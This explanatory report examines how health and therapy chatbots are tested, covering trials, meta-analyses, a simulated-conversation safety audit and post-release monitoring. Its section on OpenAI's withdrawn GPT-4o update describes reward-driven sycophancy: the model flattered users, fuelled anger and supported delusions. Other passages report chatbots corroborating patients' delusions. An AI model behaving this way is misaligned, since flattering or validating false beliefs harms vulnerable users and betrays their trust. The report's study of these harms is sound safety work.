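Scott Winters, the former pastor who is suing OpenAI, says ChatGPT's advice led him to put off treatment for six weeks. He has asked the court to stop ChatGPT's health feature until an independent audit shows it is safe, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026). OpenAI denies the claims and says ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care. An audit that used only the tests described so far would not show whether ChatGPT makes people seek care later or sooner.

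Researchers have to count both delays and needless visits, because a chatbot could prevent nearly all delays by sending everyone to hospital. Suppose 100,000 people ask about a symptom and 1,000 of them need emergency care. One version of the chatbot misses 20% of the emergencies and needlessly sends 5% of everyone else to hospital. A more cautious version misses 10% and needlessly sends 15%.

| | Emergencies missed | Needless hospital visits |
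|---|---|---|
| First version | 200 | 4,950 |
| More cautious version | 100 | 14,850 |

The cautious version catches 100 more emergencies but leads to 9,900 extra visits, or 99 for each additional emergency caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how sick those 100 people would have become and how crowded the hospitals are. Tests with vignettes can't settle this, because the researchers choose how many of the cases are emergencies.

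OpenAI could measure these outcomes in a trial that randomly assigns consenting adults to one of two versions of ChatGPT, both of which have passed the existing tests. One version would give advice straight away, as chatbots often do now. The other would first ask up to three questions about the symptoms. OpenAI has to choose between these approaches anyway, and the Oxford study suggests that the choice matters.

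ChatGPT's health feature already lets American users connect their medical records, so participants could agree to share these with outside researchers. To measure delayed care, the researchers would count emergency admissions that earlier treatment could probably have prevented, such as many cases of burst appendix. Doctors would judge each admission without knowing which version the patient had used. The researchers would count a visit as needless if it ended without treatment, admission or a new diagnosis. After a year, they would also compare deaths, nights in hospital and answers to a validated questionnaire about general health.

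Preventable admissions are uncommon, so the trial would have to be large. Suppose 2% of participants have one during the year with the first version and 1.6% with the second. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold:

people per group = 7.84 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.016 × 0.984) ÷ 0.004² ≈ 17,300

A trial with 35,000 participants would be large for medicine, but it would include only about one in 8,600 of the people who ask ChatGPT about their health each week. OpenAI would probably replace the underlying model several times during the year. It could still preserve the difference between the groups by instructing each new model to ask questions first in one group and answer first in the other.

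The researchers would need their own permission to get records from hospitals. When someone disconnects their records from ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. If the study relied on that connection, it would lose people who stopped trusting ChatGPT after bad advice.

This trial would show which version is safer, but not whether people are better off with a chatbot than without one. To test that, a health service could invite a random half of its patients to use a chatbot for medical questions, then compare the two halves' records a year later, including those of people who ignored the invitation. Many patients in both halves would already be using a chatbot, so the invitation might raise use by only 20 percentage points. If chatbot use cut preventable admissions from 2% to 1.6% among those extra users, the difference between the halves would be only 0.08 percentage points.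 Detecting it would take about 470,000 people in each half, which only a national health service or a very large insurer could provide.

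## Testing chatbots used for therapy

People who say that AI therapy works and people who say it is dangerous are often talking about different products. Researchers or companies build a therapy chatbot to treat a mental health condition. A wellness app offers features like mood tracking and breathing exercises, sometimes with a chatbot, and doesn't claim to treat anyone. Many people also confide in a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT as if it were a therapist, though its maker didn't build it for therapy.

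*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) includes surveys in which between 24% and 49% of users had turned to a chatbot for their mental health. OpenAI found a much lower share of personal use, but the findings are compatible because OpenAI counted messages, not people.

By contrast, few people can use the therapy chatbots in the best-known trials. Dartmouth College's Therabot is a research prototype that the public can't download, according to SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026). Woebot, an older therapy chatbot that mostly followed scripts, shut down in 2025, according to *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health*.

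Good results from a therapy chatbot don't show that ChatGPT is a safe therapist, because trials often exclude the people at most risk, last only a few weeks, and have staff who watch for trouble. Nobody screens ChatGPT's users, and someone who opens it for help with a budget may be telling it about his despair an hour later. Diel and colleagues note that reviews of benefits mostly cover supervised programs, while most reports of serious harm come from unsupervised use of general-purpose chatbots. ChatGPT might still provide the same benefits even if it is less safe, and researchers can test benefits and safety separately.

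### The Therabot trial

Psychologist Nicholas Jacobson and psychiatrist Michael Heinz began building Therabot in 2019, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025), they recruited 210 American adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder.

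The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to use Therabot for four weeks and put the other 104 on a waiting list, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Therabot users could open the app whenever they liked, and it prompted them daily to write about how they were feeling. The results below come from Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025).

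| Condition | Average fall in symptoms among Therabot users |
|---|---|
| Major depression | 51% |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 31% |
| High risk of an eating disorder | 19% (concerns about weight and body image) |

These percentages are changes from Therabot users' own starting scores, and people on the waiting list improved too. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 7.9 points among Therabot users and 4.2 points on the waiting list, so about half of the 51% drop would probably have happened without Therabot. The remaining 3.7 points, on a scale from 0 to 27, would still matter to a patient.

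Users also rated their relationship with Therabot about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that the eating disorder result is about prevention more than treatment, since those participants were at risk but had no established disorder.

SmarterArticles reports that clinicians monitored the participants and could intervene. This was necessary, but it means the trial tested the combination of Therabot and human oversight. If a clinician called a participant after an alarming message and the participant recovered, the recovery would count in Therabot's favor.

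### Why a waiting list exaggerates the benefit

People tend to join a depression trial when they feel especially bad, and many would feel better a month later whatever they did. Random assignment spreads these people across both groups, so their recovery inflates a before-and-after figure like the 51% but not the difference between the groups. Using a waiting list as the comparison group inflates that difference in other ways.

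People given the chatbot expect it to help, and hope can itself relieve depression. They also get a daily routine and the sense that somebody is interested in how they are doing. People on the waiting list don't get these benefits, and they know they haven't been given the chatbot.

Waiting can also slow people's recovery. A woman who has been promised an app in eight weeks may put off calling a therapist or going back to her running club because she expects the app to help. She may then recover more slowly than if she had never heard of the trial.

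Finally, participants usually score their own symptoms and know which group they are in. Someone who has spent a month with a friendly chatbot may report improvement when unsure, while someone still waiting for treatment has a reason to stress how much they need help.

In an invented example, depression scores fall by eight points among people using a therapy chatbot. The apparent benefit depends on the comparison group.

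| Comparison group | Fall in its scores | Apparent benefit of the therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 3 points | 5 points |
| Usual care, with no chatbot promised | 4 points | 4 points |
| Friendly chatbot with no therapy training | 6 points | 2 points |

The four-point benefit is the most useful figure for a patient with no prospect of other help. A health service whose patients already have ChatGPT should care more about the two-point benefit, because that is all a specialized therapy product would add.

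Weak comparisons are common. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* describes a meta-analysis of 18 trials, of which five used a waiting list, two offered the comparison group nothing, and four gave people something to read. Reading gives people something to do, but not the experience of being asked how they are.

### Trials with a stronger comparison

In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT. They assigned 44 people to ChatMind, an app that guides users towards small practical steps; 60 to ordinary conversations with ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them; and 43 to no chatbot. Both chatbot groups were supposed to have nine sessions over three weeks.

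On a standard depression questionnaire, both chatbot groups improved more than the third group, by 0.47 standard deviations with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT. Neither chatbot showed a significant benefit on a second depression questionnaire or on the measures of anxiety and wellbeing. ChatMind didn't do significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure.

The trial was too small to show that ChatGPT is as good as a therapy app. By the calculation used earlier for the loneliness trials, a trial with groups of 44 and 60 can reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The people without a chatbot were also promised ChatMind afterwards, so they were in effect on a waiting list. Because the trial excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, it provides little evidence about severe illness.

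Giving every group a chatbot also makes blinding possible. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* describes a two-week trial in which 160 people used either the scripted Woebot or a version with generative AI, and neither the participants nor the researchers knew who had which version. This design is a good way to find out what generative AI adds, but two weeks with no follow-up is too short to show whether anyone stays well.

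In the longest trial, access to a generative chatbot didn't reduce anxiety or depression among pregnant women and new mothers over a full year (Yesil 2026, *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*). *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff 2026) also reports no benefit. This is evidence about whether offering a chatbot helps, which is what a health service needs to know when deciding whether to offer one. The effect may have differed between mothers who used it heavily and those who seldom opened it.

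### The trials taken together

The newest meta-analysis, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* in November 2026, combines 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. It found a small benefit for depression and no significant benefit for anxiety, according to *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026).

SmarterArticles describes a larger review of 39 trials, from March 2026, by Jun-Seok Sohn and colleagues. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers only chatbots that use cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The table gives the improvement in standard deviations, with 95% intervals where the sources report them.

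| Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots (20 trials) | 0.21 (0.02 to 0.41) | 0.14 (−0.02 to 0.31) |
| Chatbots in general (39 trials) | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| CBT chatbots (10 trials for depression, 8 for anxiety) | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

If depression scores have a standard deviation of six points, a benefit of 0.21 standard deviations is a little over one point out of 27. When the newest meta-analysis used a stricter method, which allows for more uncertainty about how much trials differ, the interval for depression ran from −0.04 to 0.46, which includes zero benefit.

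Fourteen of those 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk. Sohn and colleagues rated 35 of the 39 trials they reviewed as high risk, mostly because participants knew they had been given a chatbot. They also found signs that trials with disappointing depression results had gone unpublished. These problems would usually make chatbots look better than they are. But *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, which covers 15 trials, found larger benefits in the higher-quality ones, so better trials may still find a benefit.

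The results are generally stronger for depression than for anxiety, possibly because treatment for anxiety often requires people to face what they fear, and a chatbot that reassures them may make it easier for them to avoid it. If so, a chatbot might do better assisting a therapist. Heinz told VTDigger that a chatbot could accompany patients through exercises in facing their fears between therapy sessions.

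Few trials follow people beyond three months. SmarterArticles cites a 2024 study by Zhong and colleagues that found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at a three-month follow-up. A month of relief is worth having, but depression often returns, so people need a treatment that keeps working after the app is no longer new.

### What the 16% figure counts

Articles about AI therapy often say that only 16% of chatbots based on large language models have had rigorous tests of whether they work. SmarterArticles traced the claim to an April 2026 preprint, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, which took the number from a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry* by Yining Hua and colleagues.

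Hua and colleagues examined 160 studies of mental health chatbots from 2020 to 2024 and sorted them by whether they tested if the program worked technically, if people would use it, or if symptoms improved. Across all the studies, including those of older scripted programs, 47% tested whether symptoms improved. Among the studies of chatbots based on language models, 16% did, and 77% were still in early validation.

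The 16% is a share of published studies, not of chatbots. Several studies might test the same chatbot, and many apps on sale might never have been studied. SmarterArticles argues that the share of products with proper tests is therefore almost certainly lower, which is plausible. The 16% also includes studies that tested for an improvement in symptoms and found none.

The figure is also out of date, because the review stops at 2024, before the Therabot results came out. The newest meta-analysis alone includes 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. In 2024 the technology was new, and researchers normally check that a program works before they test it on patients.

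### An audit of 810 simulated conversations

The trials report little about safety, so most of the evidence on harm comes from other kinds of research. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine general-purpose models in 810 conversations. In place of patients, a language model played people with one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), or a strong fear of abandonment.

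Each simulated person also wanted one of six things, such as agreement with a belief, help with a risky plan, or a closer bond with the chatbot. The researchers ran each of the resulting 30 profiles three times with each of the nine models. Another language model scored the replies from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The replies were most concerning for users with psychosis or mania and least concerning for those with OCD. A control user with no such vulnerability got much safer replies to similar requests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score (1.02), followed by GPT-5 (3.02). Grok 4 had the highest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok.

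Replies also became more concerning as conversations went on. Part of the rise comes from the study's design, because the simulated user tried to provoke a harmful reply and the conversation stopped once it succeeded or after ten turns. But when the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply with a safer one and continued the conversation, the chatbot's replies stayed safer for at least five more turns. This suggests that one bad reply makes further bad replies more likely.

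The audit is good evidence that these models can respond badly to vulnerable people, but it can't show how often they do, because most real users aren't trying to make a chatbot fail. The researchers also tested the models without any of the extra safeguards companies build into their apps, and the newest ones they tested date from 2025.

The ranking should also be read with some caution, because Claude models played the users and scored the replies. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5 in both roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. That is still lower than any other model's score, but they didn't rescore the other models the same way.

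Twenty-seven clinicians also rated some of the exchanges. Their scores correlated at 0.49 with the automatic scores and at only 0.41 with one another. The program is therefore about as reliable as an individual clinician, but clinicians often disagree about what counts as a concerning reply.

### Twenty-two kinds of harm, with unknown frequencies

A review by Diel and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026, covers 119 papers on how chatbots might harm mental health. It lists 22 kinds of harm, including bad advice, dependence, loss of privacy, and the sudden shutdown of a chatbot that someone relies on.

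All 22 come from 32 papers that discuss possible harms without presenting new data. Thirteen of the papers mention privacy, 12 mention false information, and only one mentions the risk that people will be overwhelmed by the choice of chatbots. These counts reflect how often researchers raise a concern, not how often the harm happens. Diel and colleagues call this part of the literature speculative and say the rates of harm are unclear.

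The other papers mostly provide better evidence about what chatbots write than about what happens to people who read it. Of 29 papers on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to written cases or benchmark questions, and only two examined conversations with patients.

Diel and colleagues deliberately left out papers about benefits, so we can't tell from their review whether chatbots do more harm than good. They also caution that press reports and lawsuits linking chatbots to suicides can't establish cause or show how common such cases are.

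### Delusions in long conversations

A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite strong evidence against it. In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot that the cars parked on his street form a message. The chatbot calls this a fascinating pattern and asks what the message might be. Now that the chatbot seems to agree with him, he returns with the cars' number plates. Because the chatbot's replies depend on the earlier conversation, it may treat the message as real and help him decode it.

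Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose a similar explanation, in which a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements interact with a vulnerability the user already has. Diel and colleagues describe an experiment by Yeung and colleagues that supports the chatbot's part in this. Several chatbots reinforced the delusions of simulated users, especially when the users only hinted at them. A test that uses only obvious delusions could therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is.

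*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a real patient, a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The case is unusually informative because Shah and Morrin had extracts from his conversations. But a substance had triggered his manic episode, so the chatbot at most made it worse.

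*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who believed that online media were sending him coded messages. After six weeks on medication he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. The chatbot may have kept the delusions going. It is also possible that his illness made him withdraw, and he used the chatbot because he could do so alone in his room.

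Researchers have established that chatbots can agree with delusions, and that some patients have had such conversations while ill. They haven't established that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, or how often chatbots make it worse. *The Parallel Consultation* explains that "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis. Six of the seven papers on it that Diel and colleagues reviewed contain no new data.

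With permission, doctors could compare patients' chatbot conversations with the dates when relatives first noticed symptoms. If the delusions usually came before the heavy use, chatbots would be less likely to be the original cause, though they could still prolong the illness. Researchers could also offer an extra safeguard to people who already use chatbots, choose at random who gets it first, and count relapses. This would avoid assigning vulnerable people to a chatbot that encourages delusions, which no ethics board would allow.

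### The case for and against using chatbots as therapists

The best argument for chatbot therapy is that most people who need a therapist don't have one. According to World Health Organization figures cited by SmarterArticles, more than a billion people have a mental health condition, and the median country has 13 mental health workers per 100,000 people. In low-income countries, fewer than one person in ten with depression or anxiety gets any care. Kuta and colleagues cite an estimate that even in high-income countries only 23% of people with depression get minimally adequate treatment.

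The shortage varies a lot between countries. SmarterArticles reports that in England's NHS Talking Therapies, the median service starts treatment 21 days after referral. The argument is much stronger in a country that spends four cents a head on mental health than it is in England.

Chatbots are also cheap, so even a small average benefit can be worth having. They are available at night, when a person who is panicking can't easily ring a therapist. Some people may also find it easier to be honest with a chatbot. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to disclose sadness when they believed they were talking to a computer.

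The shortage means that people need help, but it isn't evidence that chatbots provide it. The best evidence against relying on them is the small, fragile benefit for depression, the lack of benefit in the year-long trial, and the audit's results for psychosis and mania. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* also cites a study by Moore and colleagues in which widely used language models responded inappropriately to about one in five clinically sensitive prompts and did worst on delusions.

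Even a chatbot's availability at night can be harmful, because it will keep responding until morning and lost sleep can help bring on mania or psychosis. A chatbot may also be good enough to keep someone from looking for a therapist, which would be a gain if no therapist was available but a serious loss otherwise.

On this evidence, it seems reasonable for someone with mild depression and no better option to try a chatbot. Trying one is much harder to defend for someone with mania or psychosis, and a worried user can't learn from the trials which of these conditions they have.

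### What an adequate trial would include

A health service deciding whether to offer a therapy chatbot to adults with depression should test it by randomly assigning participants to the therapy chatbot, a general-purpose chatbot, or usual care. It should not promise the usual-care group a chatbot later, because that would give them a reason to wait for one. Participants should report their symptoms in questionnaires, and interviewers who don't know the group assignments should also assess them.

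To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups, with 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the trial needs:

people per group = 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.2² = 392

If starting scores correlate at 0.5 with scores a year later, the number of participants needed per group falls to 0.75 × 392, or 294. If 40% of participants drop out, the researchers have to recruit 490 per group, or 1,470 in all, which is seven times the size of the Therabot trial.

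**Adverse events.** Before the trial starts, the researchers should define which harms they will count, such as a marked worsening of depression, a suicide attempt, a psychiatric admission, a new delusion or manic episode, or stopping treatment on a chatbot's advice. They should ask all three groups about these harms every month and try hardest to reach the people who have stopped replying. They need the usual-care group's figures to tell whether, for example, five admissions among chatbot users are more than expected.

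Trials will still miss rare harms. If none of 106 users suffers a particular harm, its true rate could be nearly 3%. With 490 users, it could be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 people in every million, so researchers have to keep checking for harms after a chatbot's release.

A crisis plan should name who reads an alert, how quickly they must act, and when they phone the participant or call emergency services. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a supervised pilot in which 8% of participants triggered at least one alert. A clinician promptly reviewed every alert, and none met the threshold for a phone call, but the pilot had excluded people with suicidal thoughts.

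Automatic alerts also need checking. In *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health*, researchers in Berlin read transcripts twice a week but didn't measure how often the system missed a risk. A twice-weekly review is fine for improving a program but far too slow to help someone in immediate danger. All three groups need the same access to emergency help, and the researchers running the trial should publish how often staff stepped in. If a company later sells the chatbot without those staff, the trial no longer shows that it is safe.

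Researchers should measure symptoms after one month, three months, six months and a year, including in people who stopped using the chatbot in the first week. They should also record who has started therapy or medication. If the chatbot group has the same symptoms as the comparison group after a year but has needed less treatment, that is a benefit. If fewer people in the chatbot group sought treatment and their symptoms are worse, the chatbot may have kept them from getting proper care.

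**Model updates.** In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, people using free ChatGPT accounts started on GPT-4o and switched to a smaller model when they reached their message limit, so even this three-week trial tested more than one model. In a year-long trial, the company will probably want to replace the model altogether.

The simplest rule is to keep the same model throughout, if the company agrees to maintain it. Otherwise, the researchers should run every replacement through a fixed set of simulated conversations, such as the audit's 30 profiles, and reject it if its replies are more dangerous than the old model's. They should allow urgent safety fixes at any time and log the date of each one. If they recruit and randomly assign people throughout the year, they can compare the chatbot and usual-care groups separately for people who joined before a switch and those who joined after. With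 about 245 people per group before the switch and 245 after, they could detect a large loss of benefit but not a small one, so a completely redesigned chatbot would need a new trial.

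## Detecting rare harms after release and correcting the model

A trial can show that a harm is uncommon, but not that it never happens. If 100 people use a chatbot in a trial and none of them comes to harm, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate each person has a 97% chance of being fine, and the chance that all 100 are fine is 0.97 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 5%. Researchers conventionally don't rule out a rate until it makes their result less likely than that. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three:

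highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of people studied without a case

The rule also gives the sample size needed to detect a rare harm. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 10,000, researchers need to study about 30,000 people. The Therabot trial gave its chatbot to 106. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a harm this rare would have affected 50,000 of them.

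One case wouldn't prove much anyway, because most of these harms also happen to people who don't use chatbots. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 adults enter a psychiatric hospital each year, and that a chatbot raises this to 11. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, a trial would need:

people per group = 7.84 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0011 × 0.9989) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 1.6 million

Nobody will run that trial before releasing a chatbot, so rare harms have to be found through post-market monitoring, which means tracking a product's safety after it goes on sale. Drug regulators have the most experience with this.

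### How drug regulators find rare harms

In August 1998 the United States licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies. In the trials, 5 of about 10,000 vaccinated babies developed a dangerous folding of the bowel, compared with 1 of about 4,600 unvaccinated babies, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Within a year, the national system for tracking side effects had received 15 reports of the same condition.

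Officials compared the number of reports with the number expected by chance. Babies had received about 1.5 million doses, and about 15 of them would have developed the condition in the week after a dose by coincidence. The number of reports was therefore unremarkable, but doctors report only a fraction of the cases they see. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while it investigated. Researchers then compared the vaccination records of babies who had developed the condition with those of babies who hadn't, and found a clear link. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999. It had caused roughly one extra case per 10,000 babies. The makers of the two vaccines that replaced it tested each on more than 60,000 babies.

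Regulators also look for drugs with an unusual pattern of reports:

reporting ratio = share of this drug's reports that mention a reaction ÷ share of other drugs' reports that mention it

Suppose 40 of 2,000 reports about one drug (2%) mention liver failure, compared with 0.5% of reports about other drugs. The ratio is 4, and researchers usually investigate further when it is above 2. But the ratio measures what people report, so a frightening news story can raise it without any change in the drug. To check, researchers link pharmacy records to hospital records and see whether admissions rise after patients start taking the drug. They can also compare each patient's months on the drug with the same patient's months off it.

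### What is different about a chatbot

No doctor prescribes a chatbot, so none warns the user about side effects or asks about them a month later. A psychiatrist who admits a man with mania may never learn that he had been up all night talking to ChatGPT. The man may not report it either. In Anthropic's disempowerment study, people who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversation above average.

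A pharmacy records how many pills it dispensed, but no health record shows a patient's exposure to a chatbot, meaning how long they spend with it and what they discuss. The chatbot company also can't link exposure to harm by itself, because it knows how long each patient uses the chatbot but the hospital has the diagnosis.

It can also be hard to tell which product caused a harm, because a company runs several models at once and changes them often. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and kept the same name for all of them.

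Expected rates matter even more for a product with so many users. About 25 in 100,000 adults develop psychosis for the first time each year. At that rate, about 300,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users will do so within a year even if ChatGPT has no effect on anyone. Newspapers could therefore report a new case every day for years without showing that chatbots cause psychosis. If ChatGPT raised the rate by a tenth, it would cause about 30,000 extra cases that year, none of which would look different from the rest.

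Some researchers and governments have proposed better ways to report harms. In February 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents, to make reports from different countries comparable. The following month *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws in AI models, legal protection for people who report them in good faith, and a shared system for sending each report to every company whose models might have the same flaw. Sharing reports would help a lot, since chatbots from different companies tend to fail in similar ways. But both proposals cover AI in general, and an incident form is better suited to a single event, such as a chatbot recommending a dangerous dose, than to a gradual harm, such as a friendship fading over a year.

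A useful report about a chatbot would give the date, the product and model version, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations. It would also record when the person's symptoms began and, with permission, include the conversation. Companies choose what to publish, except for incidents they must disclose by law, so copies of reports should also go to someone outside the company.

Chatbot companies have two advantages over drug makers. They often have an exact record of what the product did, and can replay the conversation to a new model to see whether it makes the same mistake. They can also run very large comparisons. If OpenAI gave an update to a random 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users, the group would include 12 million people, more than enough to detect one extra case in 10,000 if the company could observe the harm. It could count messages that mention suicide, for example,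 but it could count hospital admissions only among people who agreed to share their records. It would also have to continue the comparison for months, whereas most such tests are run to decide whether to release an update.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that the model flattered users excessively and even supported delusions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

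The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A small change in the mix of signals can change which reply scores highest, as an invented example shows.

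| Reply | Main score | Thumbs score | Combined, thumbs count for 20% | Combined, thumbs count for 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 6.8 |
| Flattering | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 6.9 |

At a weight of 20%, the honest reply still scores higher, but at 30% the model learns to flatter. OpenAI doesn't give the weights it used, but it thinks the new signal weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. Other changes in the update, including ones to memory, may have contributed. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

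Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mainly covered help that a malicious user could exploit, along with answers about suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives two versions to different groups of users, and compared ratings, preferences and patterns of use. People seemed to like the new version. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although the company was researching emotional reliance. Some of the experienced staff who try out each model said that this one felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released the update.

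The A/B test could hardly have caught the problem, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win approval and then judged it partly by approval. The more the model flattered people, the better it scored. The test was otherwise well designed, but it measured the wrong outcome. If reviewers had read a few hundred replies from each version and counted how often the model endorsed a bad plan, they would probably have spotted the difference.

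Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has a whole section on avoiding sycophancy. OpenAI had stated this goal but had not required anyone to check that a model met it before launch. In its first public explanation, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

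After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems such as deception or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to let some volunteers try models early, and to announce subtle updates along with their known limitations. The promise to act on testers' doubts is the most important of these and the hardest for outsiders to verify, because they may never learn of a launch that OpenAI blocked for this reason.

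OpenAI corrected the model within days because the update flattered so many people that complaints arrived almost at once. If the update had instead encouraged a delusion in 1 user in 10,000 and behaved normally with everyone else, the 50,000 people affected would have been scattered around the world, and many would have been convinced that the chatbot was right. OpenAI also hasn't reported following up with people who acted on the April model's advice, so nobody knows how many left a job or a marriage that weekend and later regretted it.

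### Users in distress

By September 2025, OpenAI had begun sending some conversations that showed signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said follow safety guidelines more consistently. This was part of a 120-day plan, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). On 3 October the company updated GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, and on 27 October it published estimates of how many users were in trouble and how much the model's responses had improved.

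The figures in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). "Bad replies" are those that fall short of the behaviour OpenAI wants.

| | Possible psychosis or mania | Possible suicidal planning or intent | Possible heightened emotional attachment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in bad replies in real use, against August's GPT-5 | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
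| Fall in bad replies in clinicians' grading, against GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Automated test score, August | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Automated test score, October | 92% | 91% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% was about 560,000 people and 0.15% was 1.2 million. The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice.

These estimates are uncertain, as OpenAI says, because false alarms can outnumber real cases when a problem is this rare. Only 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the detection system wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000, errors alone could produce that figure. OpenAI doesn't publish the system's error rates. The system will also miss people, including anyone who hides what they are thinking.

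Even if the shares are right, they don't show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. About one American adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, and some of those people will mention it to a chatbot they use every day. To learn whether ChatGPT makes things worse, researchers would need an expected rate for similar people who don't use it, but no one has a weekly figure for what those people would have typed. The estimates do show that many vulnerable people are talking to ChatGPT, which is reason enough to improve its replies.

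Psychiatrists and psychologists graded the models by comparing more than 1,800 replies from the new model and earlier ones in difficult conversations. They agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. How good this is depends on how many replies were bad. If half were, two clinicians marking at random would agree 50% of the time, and 74%, the middle of the range, would be a fair result. If only a fifth were bad, two clinicians who each marked a random fifth as bad would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), and 74% would be only slightly better than chance.

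The clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the automated tests did. On the test for psychosis and mania, the failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%, while the clinicians saw a drop of 39%. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with August's GPT-5, which may explain some of the gap. Another reason is how OpenAI chose the test cases. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), it built the new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. If an old model and a new one each fail one case in five at random, and a tester keeps only the cases the old model failed, the old model scores 0% and the new one 80%, even though they are equally good.

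OpenAI sensibly chose hard cases, because easy ones can't show further progress, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The clinicians' results are probably the best guide to the improvement. They found 39% fewer bad replies, which is encouraging, but the other 61% remained.

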